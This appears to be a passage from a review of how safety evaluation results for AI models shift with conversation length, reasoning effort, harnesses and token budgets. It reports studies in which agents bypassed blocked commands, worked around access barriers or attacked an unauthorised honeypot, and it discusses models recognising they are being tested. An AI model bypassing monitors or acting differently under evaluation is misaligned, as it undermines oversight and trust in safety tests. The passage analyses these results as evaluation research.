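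Gamage's main result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with positive instructions held at 100%. Those figures describe the ban on bullet points in a single model, Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each length. The same model's results on other rules were less dramatic:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
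| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage recorded compliance rule by rule for only four of the 12 models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as the session went on, but it broke one of the requirements in more than half of its trials from the start. Nemotron's results rose and fell without a clear trend. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in every session of this kind. The contrast between prohibitions and requirements holds for some rules and models, but the evidence doesn't show that it holds in general.

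To find the cause, Gamage ran the session in three versions. Arm A was the plain conversation. Arm B added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Arm C replaced them with descriptions of 20 monitoring tools that had the same structure but a neutral subject. Arm C's results should resemble arm B's if the number of tokens makes agents break rules, and arm A's if the content of the descriptions does.

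Arm C's results were closer to arm A's. Gamage estimates that the number of tokens explained 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral descriptions were longer, averaging 620 tokens against 482, which strengthens the case against token count as the cause. But Gamage ran arm C on only these two models, and neither is among those in which he had observed prohibitions fading. The increase in failures was also small, about 13 points in Gemini and 7 in Llama.

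Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Across all trials, failures rose with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns, which again suggests that volume is the cause. In Mistral Large 3, the extra tools lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no clear difference after that. Compliance in both arms was 53% at turn 10, 37% at turn 13 and 20% at turn 25. If the added descriptions were crowding out the rule, compliance should have remained lower with the extra tools at these later turns.

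Imitation could explain this pattern. Once a model has used bullet points, it may copy them from its own earlier responses. An incident number in every response would reinforce the positive rule in the same way. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and proposes testing it by replacing the history with one in which the agent never broke a rule, but nobody has run that test yet.

Gamage also proposes a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule drops below 50%, as a guide to when operators should repeat their rules. This is useful because it defines effective length by a safety behaviour instead of by reading comprehension. But 50% is far too low for a rule such as "never reveal a password", and the estimates are fragile. Gamage defines the measure on arm B, but his value for Qwen 3.5, 7.1 turns, fits only arm A, because Qwen's compliance in arm B was already 10% at turn 5.

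Formatting rules are easy to check, but breaking them harms nobody. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that protect the user, such as asking for approval before deleting an email. The user gives the agent a task and a rule, talks about other things, and later asks the agent to resume the task. Shen and colleagues separately varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task while breaking the rule.

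| | User repeats the rule | Rule appears only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Violations rose twelvefold when the history was long and the model had to recall the rule from it. A long history did no harm if the user repeated the rule, nor did having to recall the rule from a short history. In all seven models in the study, having to recall the rule reduced safe completions more when the history was long. The long histories held only about 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window, but those tokens were spread over 56 to 160 turns. Two models could be tested with the same number of tokens and the same share of the window while one had to remember a rule for 100 more turns.

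Rules are harder to recall when they change during a conversation. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, models became less accurate even with one fixed rule. When the user added or replaced rules at arbitrary points, accuracy dropped by 27% on average between the first turn and the last.

### Histories that make an agent safer

A longer history can also make agents behave more safely. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) let agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before giving them a harmful one. All seven open-weight models they tested behaved more safely after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.7% safe responses to 57.8%, and the safest model, Gemma 4 26B, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. On AgentHarm, the benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues padded, the average gain was 23 points.

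The agents remained about as good at ordinary tool use, so the improvement didn't come from a loss of ability. It easily could have in a variant of the experiment, in which Sun, Liu and Weng replaced the agents' earlier work with short, agreeable replies such as "Sure, I can help". Llama 3.3 70B then gave safe responses to 86% of harmful requests instead of 62%, but models given this history tended to answer in plain text and stop calling tools. On one test of tool use, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78% to 50%.

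These findings are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, even though the effect of length on safety differs between the two experiments. In the cold-start experiment, the agent has to recognise a new harmful request at the end of the context. In the other experiment, the request is harmless in itself, but the agent has to recall an old rule that limits how to carry it out. A long history of routine work could help with recognition and hinder recall.

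### What padding leaves out of real conversations

Padding lengthens the input but doesn't test how a model responds to argument, flattery or persistence. In a real conversation, the user responds to what the model has said, and the model's earlier replies become part of the input. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes models that refused harmful requests at first but became much more likely to comply as a simulated hostile user persisted. The researchers suggest that early concessions made later ones easier. They caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause, since a message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful aim.

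*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to real use. The researchers took conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers restored 350 earlier messages. Some of this increase could be due to models imitating bad replies in the restored messages. But in a separate analysis that controlled for the earlier replies, models still discouraged harm about 4 percentage points less often for every 100 additional messages.

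Replaying a conversation gives every model the same history, which makes the models easier to compare, but the history is partly artificial. Most of the earlier replies came from GPT-4o, and a newer model's replies might never have led the conversation to that point. The tested model's reply also doesn't affect what the user says next. A live conversation would remove both problems, but the evaluator could no longer hold the input constant because each model would produce its own history.

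The replays also lacked the memory features of real chat services. A product may carry over information from earlier conversations, or summarise old messages to save space, so that the model no longer receives the full history. Moore and colleagues found a sign that such differences matter when they reran GPT-4o on conversations that had mostly come from GPT-4o. It showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because the researchers had picked these conversations for their harmful replies, but missing memory and system prompts may account for some of it.

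## Experiments that vary how long the model reasons

Reasoning may make a model safer by letting it check a request against its rules before answering. If so, a comparison at unequal reasoning effort favours the model that reasons more. Alternatively, training may have already fixed how the model reacts to most requests, so the reasoning only elaborates a decision the model made on reading the prompt. The difference in effort would then hardly matter for refusals, although it might still matter when models act as agents.

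### How early a model decides to refuse

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied when refusal is determined in four open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can inspect their internal states. They gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests, and four classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to forecast the outcome of that vote from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, before the model had written any reasoning.

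The probe correctly ranked a randomly chosen refusal against a randomly chosen compliant response 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When it classified single cases, its average accuracy over refusals and compliant responses was 76% to 88%. A second probe that used only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the signal wasn't in the wording. The signal appeared abruptly as the model finished reading the prompt.

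Even when a signal appears early, later reasoning could still affect the response, so Ri and colleagues tested this separately. They sampled eight reasoning traces (the text a model writes while reasoning) for each prompt, cut each trace short at various points, and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those responses that are refusals. This is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Even with only the first 20% of the trace, average disagreement was below 0.2 in every model; a value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95% of responses agreeing. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point didn't change the pattern.

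Ri and colleagues had three frontier models label each sentence of the reasoning traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once, but 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Most occurred when at least 95% of the sampled responses already agreed. Seeing a model weigh both sides in a trace is therefore little evidence that the weighing affected its response. Nearly all the switches that did have an effect moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

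All four models are small by current standards, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently, though they cite earlier work in which increasing size alone did not fix safety failures. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that reasoning had a larger effect on refusals. The study gave four open models 1,946 prompts, many of them borderline, and sampled five reasoning traces per prompt and five responses per trace. Fixing the trace removed much of the variation among responses in all four models, so the trace affected whether the model refused. If refusal had been determined before the reasoning began, responses from different traces would have differed no more than responses from the same trace.

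The study then examined when in the trace the outcome was settled, using the 32 prompts for each model on which the trace made the most difference. For a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Given a request about identity theft, this model always refused after one opening sentence that described somebody asking for this information, and almost always complied after another in which it set out to work out how the crime might be done. For GPT-OSS-20B, which both studies tested, the outcome was settled more gradually.

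The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many with an obvious answer, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the prompts on which reasoning mattered. A probe that is right 88% of the time is wrong on the other 12%, where reasoning may have mattered. Ri and colleagues also found that inserting a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's rate of complying with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%. But its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%, so the reminder made the model more cautious without making it much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

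A single response to a borderline prompt is weak evidence, because the same model at the same effort setting may refuse or comply depending on how its reasoning happens to begin.

### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning on and off, taking the majority result from 32 responses to each prompt. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result in both settings. With reasoning on, three of the models complied more often, which reduced needless refusals but increased harmful help. GPT-OSS-20B complied less often, with the opposite effects. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

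A change on up to 30% of prompts is large enough that the ranking of two models whose refusal rates differ by a few points could easily reverse if one ran with reasoning and the other without.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) extended the comparison to 18 models, including five pairs of related models, each pair from one developer, in which only one model reasons. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless but sensitive prompts in each of three runs. Their measure, "safety calibration", is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

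| Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model | Calibration, reasoning | Calibration, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The reasoning model was clearly better only in the DeepSeek pair, and clearly worse in the o4-mini and Qwen3 pairs. In the other two pairs, the difference was smaller than 0.14, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect.

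Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ has less than half as many parameters as Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI trained o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini differently. The Qwen3 pair is the closest to a controlled test because the two versions share a base model. The non-reasoning version refused 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 15.3 points fewer of the harmless ones. This is strong evidence against a general safety benefit from reasoning, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer training may have changed the result.

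DeepSeek R1's advantage may come from its training rather than from how much it reasons. The researchers also tested a smaller model that was trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces but did not undergo R1's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The smaller model wrote longer traces than R1 but refused only 65% of harmful prompts, compared with 85% for R1. Both wrongly refused 8% of harmless prompts. The researchers attribute R1's higher refusal rate on harmful prompts to reinforcement learning, but R1 has 671 billion parameters and the smaller model has 32 billion, so size could explain some of the difference.

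Li and colleagues (2026), by contrast, evaluated 32 models and found that reasoning models were generally safer. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* attributes the disagreement to Li and colleagues' measure, the rate at which attacks succeed, which doesn't count needless refusals. For example, o4-mini, a reasoning model, refused 96% of harmful prompts and GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90%, so o4-mini looks safer if only harmful prompts count. But o4-mini also refused 49% of harmless prompts, compared with about 7% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

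Whether o4-mini is safer depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with helping with a harmful request. If a needless refusal counts λ times as much, o4-mini scores 96 − 49λ and the other model scores 90 − 7λ. o4-mini therefore scores higher only if a needless refusal is less than one-seventh as bad as a harmful answer. That weighting is defensible for questions about dangerous pathogens, but much harder to defend for a general assistant.

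The traces suggest a similar trade-off. When a model explicitly deliberated over whether to comply, it made the right decision on 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless ones. When it assessed the request but treated the answer as straightforward, it was right on 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. Average accuracy across the two types of prompt was 81% with explicit deliberation and 79% without it, so deliberation mostly came with a different mix of errors. It may help more than these figures suggest, since models may deliberate more over hard requests.

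Evaluators can't always create a matched pair by telling a reasoning model not to reason. In the same study, five of seven reasoning models kept writing out their reasoning when the researchers tried to suppress it. Only one of the two that stopped became worse calibrated.

Reasoning seems more useful when the harm isn't obvious. Fu and colleagues found that when models had to infer a request's harmful aim, they generally refused less often as inputs got longer and more often as reasoning effort increased, and that effort made more difference when the input was long. An early decision may be good enough when a model can recognise the harm on first reading, but not when it has to piece information together. If so, a test made up of short, openly harmful requests would understate the effect of reasoning effort.

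### Acting while the world keeps moving

A robot standing in a crowd might cause harm while its model reasons, unlike a chatbot that takes a minute to refuse a request. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that steered a delivery robot through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles and slippery surfaces. At each step, the model received recent camera images and a text description of its position, and chose one of 16 actions, such as moving two metres, turning or waiting. The simulation continued while the model was deciding.

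At the models' default effort on the hardest setting, Xu and colleagues recorded an average of 40.7 collisions per episode, 34.3 during reasoning and the rest during actions. When they paused the simulation during reasoning, the average fell to 3.3. They also changed the instructions about timing, so the pause may not explain the whole difference. The ranking of the models changed too. Inkling had the fewest collisions with the pause, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest when the simulation kept running.

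The researchers ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort on the same 36 routes. The robots' surroundings kept moving while the models reasoned. Raising effort from the default to the highest level tested increased the average from 40.7 to 62.0 collisions per episode. Collisions during reasoning rose from 34.3 to 56.1, while collisions during actions fell from 6.4 to 5.9. The robots reached their destinations about equally often.

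Fable 5.1, for example, made slightly more progress per decision at maximum effort, and its collisions during actions fell from 5.4 to 4.2. But each response took 51.9 seconds instead of 5.8, which left it exposed to passing pedestrians for far longer, and its collisions during reasoning rose from 13.6 to 60.7.

With more reasoning, collisions during actions fell in five of the eight models and rose in the other three. In GPT-6 Astra, they more than doubled, from 8.0 to 17.0.

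These totals exaggerate the number of separate accidents, because the simulator can count one sustained contact several times. A brush with a pedestrian also counts the same as a crash with a vehicle. Vehicle crashes, which end an episode, fell from 17 to 14 over 288 episodes when effort increased. That drop is too small to show that higher effort prevents serious crashes, but the sharp rise in collisions did not come from vehicle crashes, the most serious kind.

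Response times also depend on the service that runs the model, so faster servers would reduce the collisions even if the model's judgement stayed the same. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of a complete robot system but a less direct test of the model.

#### How the baseline decides the verdict

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why any description of "more effort" needs to state the starting level. Its default in this experiment was low effort, while every other model's default was the middle of its three levels. The total reasoning time in the table is approximate because it is the average response time multiplied by the average number of decisions.

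| Sol's effort | Seconds per response | Decisions per episode | Total reasoning time | Collisions during reasoning | Collisions during actions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (default) | 10.2 | 72.9 | 744 s | 29.2 | 7.5 | 36.8 |
| Medium | 9.3 | 60.2 | 560 s | 24.6 | 3.6 | 28.2 |
| Max | 13.0 | 53.8 | 699 s | 29.0 | 2.5 | 31.5 |

Maximum effort reduced Sol's collisions by 14% compared with the default but increased them by 12% compared with medium effort. A report that gave only one of these comparisons would mislead readers about how effort affects this model.

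The number of decisions explains much of the pattern. At medium effort, Sol reached its destination in fewer steps than at low effort and responded slightly faster, so it spent less time reasoning in total. At maximum effort it took fewer steps still, but its slower responses offset most of the time saved. Across the eight models at their default settings, the product of response time and number of decisions accounted for 93% of the variation in collisions.

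The choice of setting also decides which of OpenAI's two models looks safer. The table gives collisions per episode.

| | Low | Medium | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 | 29.8 (default) | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 (default) | 28.2 | 31.5 |

Whether Astra or Sol has fewer collisions depends on the reasoning effort at which each runs. At their default settings, Astra has 7 fewer than Sol. When both run at medium effort, Sol has 1.6 fewer, so Astra's lead at the defaults depends on Sol running at low effort. Astra has about 17 fewer when both run at low effort, and Sol has about 20 fewer when both run at maximum effort.

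The smallest of these differences may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues repeated Sol's default runs on eight routes with different arrangements of pedestrians and other moving actors, and the average had a standard deviation of 2.2 collisions. The 1.6-collision lead at medium effort is therefore too small to rely on, and the 3.3-collision difference between Sol's medium and maximum effort is also uncertain. The large gaps between Astra and Sol at low and maximum effort are much harder to attribute to chance.

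Effort levels are easier to match by name between two models from one developer than across several developers. Xu and colleagues warn that their levels are relative to each model's own scale and do not represent equal reasoning budgets across providers. "High" was the top level they tested for Gemini 3.8 Flash but the default for Fable 5.1. Among the models that ran at a level called "high", the average response time ranged from 5.2 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 to 42.8 seconds for a DeepSeek model. Part of that eightfold range comes from the services that ran the models, but it still shows that the label is a poor guide to how much a model reasons.

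### Restriction tests at maximum effort

Developers sometimes use different levels of reasoning effort for different kinds of test. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those settings account for the vast majority of use. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to find the limit of what the models could do. Readers therefore can't combine the two sets of results to describe one configuration.

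The GPT-6 Astra system card reports results at maximum effort for three propensity tests that measure whether a model respects restrictions. OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards. In the first, a monitoring model has just blocked one of the agent's commands. In the second, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. The third is a honeypot in which the agent gets a very hard hacking task, and OpenAI plants an easier target nearby that the agent has no permission to attack.

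| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |

The two models are well matched in effort, and the gaps on warnings and the honeypot are large. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and warnings after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on them. OpenAI later reran slightly updated versions, in which Sol's rate rose to 7.3% on blocked commands and 59.6% on the honeypot while Astra's stayed at zero, and these changes are too small to undermine the result.

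The quoted rates were measured at maximum effort, so the gap may not be equally wide at low or medium effort. In the software-repair experiment by Sun, Kwon and colleagues, Sol looked up the official fix nearly five times as often at extra-high effort as at low. If its attacks on the honeypot follow the same pattern, the gap would shrink at low effort, since Astra's rate cannot fall below zero. But software repair is a different task, and a gap between the same two models can also widen at low effort. OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer factual errors than Sol, and that the difference is especially large at very low reasoning settings.

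OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives Sol's honeypot rate as 48.2% instead of 55.4% and describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", which could mean two things. If "maximum" means the highest rate, 48.2% is inconsistent with the 55.4% that OpenAI measured at maximum effort. If it means the best result, Sol behaved better at an effort level other than maximum, and the gap does depend on effort.

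A difference in counting is a more likely explanation. In the rerun, Sol attempted to attack the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, a difference of 6.6 points. The two earlier figures differ by 7.2 points, which would fit if the card reports attempts and the post reports successes. The post also appears to use the narrower count for blocked commands. Its 0.29% figure for Sol matches the share of cases in which Sol exploited a weakness in the monitoring set-up, and leaves out the more common retries. The lower honeypot figure is therefore poor evidence about the effect of reasoning effort.

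Running both models at maximum effort also has a drawback, because a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to work out that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes good results weaker evidence of safety, since the model might behave differently in real use. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that at extra-high effort Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6%.

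Comparing Astra at maximum effort with GPT-5.5 at extra-high would give a gap of 22.9 points, but 9.5 of those points come from raising Astra's effort. With both models at extra-high, the gap is 13.4 points. The extra reasoning may have made Astra more likely to state its suspicions without making it more suspicious. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

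Testing at several effort levels would help with both problems, since it would show the levels at which misbehaviour and awareness each increase. OpenAI already took this approach to measuring performance in its GPT-5.6 system card, which replaced single scores with curves across effort levels so that readers could compare what a model can do at each level with how much reasoning it needs.

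## Experiments that vary the harness, question format and token budget

In a task that takes hundreds of steps, the effects of window size and reasoning effort depend on the harness, which determines how much earlier work the model receives at each step, when a summary replaces old steps (compaction), and when the run stops.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a budget of 10 million tokens. Each step adds 5,000 tokens to the context, and the harness resends the whole context to the model each time. All of these tokens count towards the budget, as in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. With compaction, whenever the context reaches 130,000 tokens, the harness replaces it with a 10,000-token summary.

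| Set-up | Steps | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000-token window, no compaction | 40 | Window is full, with 5.9M tokens unspent |
| 1,000,000-token window, no compaction | 62 | Budget |
| Either window, with compaction | About 130 | Budget |

A window five times as large gives the agent only 22 more steps, because rereading a long history uses up the token budget. Compaction more than doubles the number of steps and removes the difference between the two windows. If higher reasoning effort doubled the tokens added at each step, the agent with the larger window would get 44 steps instead of 62, and each step would have to be better to make up for the loss.

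For every model, McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window in their study. A model with a million-token window would never use more than about 13% of it. Using the same threshold makes the models easier to compare, but it could understate the performance of a model that works well with a longer history.

Testing without compaction can also understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability, when the harness used compaction. But compaction could also make an agent less safe, because the agent can no longer follow a rule the user set at the start if the summary leaves it out.

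### Short safety questions in three harnesses

A harness can change a safety score even when the whole test item fits easily in the context window. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models 2,617 short questions, once by direct call and once through each of three harnesses. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

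The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third tests sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinions. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones.

In the ReAct harness, the model can use a calculator and a scratchpad and search the prompt before it answers. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. The map-reduce harness splits the question into smaller questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call, and combines the results in a final call.

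Direct calls produced a safe answer 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered that by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating two results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The table shows the change in points on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
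| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic had a small effect on average, but it lowered the bias score by 7.6 points and raised the misconceptions score by 4.1. With a larger share of bias questions, its average effect would have fallen outside the 2-point margin. The loss on bias came from questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, where the right response is to say so.

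The wording of the review instructions probably explains this. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and changed only the instructions on what the model should check. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in every model, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models more often replied that the passage didn't give the answer when it did. This excess caution counts as a failure on BBQ, although many readers wouldn't call it unsafe.

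The ReAct result is weak evidence about real agents because the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records. In the rest, the harness called the model just once, much as in the direct condition.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras traced 150 runs, half of which started with options in the text. The options reached none of the first workers and only 8 of the 273 second and third workers. The final call received the full question again, so it had to choose among options that most workers had not received.

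To test whether this caused the loss, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 regained 91% of the answers it had lost, DeepSeek V3.2 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Together, the five models had lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, or 60%. The missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss, but not all. The 60% is approximate because Gringras also added an instruction for workers to take the options into account.

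Knowing that a harness is called "map-reduce" isn't enough to predict its effect. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with the popular toolkit LangChain, in which the workers received the original question, lowered it by 4 points.

### Multiple choice or free answers

Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats on 220 matched items, using five of the models. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

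The grader changed along with the question format, so these gaps may not come from format alone. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-form ones. If that model was lenient, the measured safety gains are too large. An audit of 30 free-form answers on BBQ found no lenient judgments, but the auditor was also a language model.

Which model is less sycophantic seems to depend on the question format. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 gave an independent answer 57.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. With free-form answers, the rates were 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for Opus 4.6.

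However, this comparison used only 70 sycophancy questions. On the full set of 500, also multiple-choice, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% when called directly. The apparent reversal may therefore be due as much to the choice of questions as to the format. Opus's gain of 32.9 points is better evidence of a format effect, since both scores come from the same 70 questions.

Scoring software can create differences of this size by accident. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a program that looked for a single capital letter counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. One framework tended to answer in full sentences and another in single letters, so the error widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, and the gap fell to 15 points after he fixed it.

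### Opposite effects on different models

On the 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce made almost no difference on average because large changes in individual models' scores cancelled out. The table gives the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
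| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A buyer who compared the models through direct calls would find Opus 38 points better than Llama 4. In a product built on this map-reduce harness, the difference would be 2.4 points, and GPT-5.2 would do better than both.

Opus may have done worse because it passed on more information about the user. Half of its sets of smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. When a set did, Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Gringras warns that this is only an association. Questions that lead a model to mention politics may also be the ones on which it tends to agree with the user.

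Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, a possible conflict of interest because this could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus from the average reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding holds.

### How reliable one overall score is

If the ranking of models depends on the benchmark and the harness, an average over all of them may say little about which model is safer. Gringras measured this with a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and harnesses. At 1, the differences would carry over completely, and at 0, they would depend entirely on which tests the evaluator happened to choose. The formula is

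G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the stable differences between models and E is the variance that comes from the choice of tests.

The estimate was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variation in average scores reflects lasting differences between the models. Gringras puts V, the variance in the models' stable scores, at about 0.00069, so these scores typically differ from their mean by 2.6 percentage points. The remaining variance, E, must then be about three times as large, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A lead of three or four points in the overall score could easily come from the choice of tests.

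The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from worthless to very good for ranking models. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation includes only five models, as Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. The study therefore doesn't prove that overall safety scores are unreliable, but it doesn't justify relying on this one. Gringras projects a coefficient of only 0.51 for a much larger study with eight harnesses and 12 benchmarks.

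### Reasoning modes and long inputs in the same study

The study doesn't match the models' reasoning settings. DeepSeek V3.2 ran in non-thinking mode, while GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model. Each model kept the same mode throughout, so the mismatch doesn't affect how much its score changed between harnesses. But the difference between the direct scores, 70.2% for DeepSeek and 73.4% for GPT-5.2, could reflect the reasoning settings as well as the models.

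The mismatch may matter little on these benchmarks. When Gringras prompted five models to reason step by step on 200 questions, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 points (DeepSeek) to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 30 points on the same questions. However, prompting a model to reason is a weaker change than turning on a thinking mode, so DeepSeek might have gained more with its thinking mode on.

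A configuration error may have hurt reasoning models. Gringras had planned to allow 2,048 output tokens in the harnesses, but the software applied the 1,024-token limit for direct calls to the harnesses too. He excluded 625 empty answers, 519 of which had reached the limit. On multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out.

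Gringras also collected answers with long inputs but left them out of the main analysis. Judging by the totals, each model answered each question once with a long input, presumably in a single harness. The only separate result for long inputs comes from a small pilot on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek, running in the map-reduce harness, answered 33.3% of 57 questions correctly with short inputs and 69.7% of 66 with long ones.

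That gap is too large to be due to chance alone, and it conflicts with the usual finding that long inputs lower accuracy. But the two conditions covered different numbers of questions, so one set may have been easier. It is still unclear whether long inputs make these harnesses safer or less safe.

### Token budgets in hacking tests

Evaluators of long agent tasks must also decide when to stop the run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% is probably a relative increase, because a gain of 59 percentage points would be almost 19 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 16 on average.

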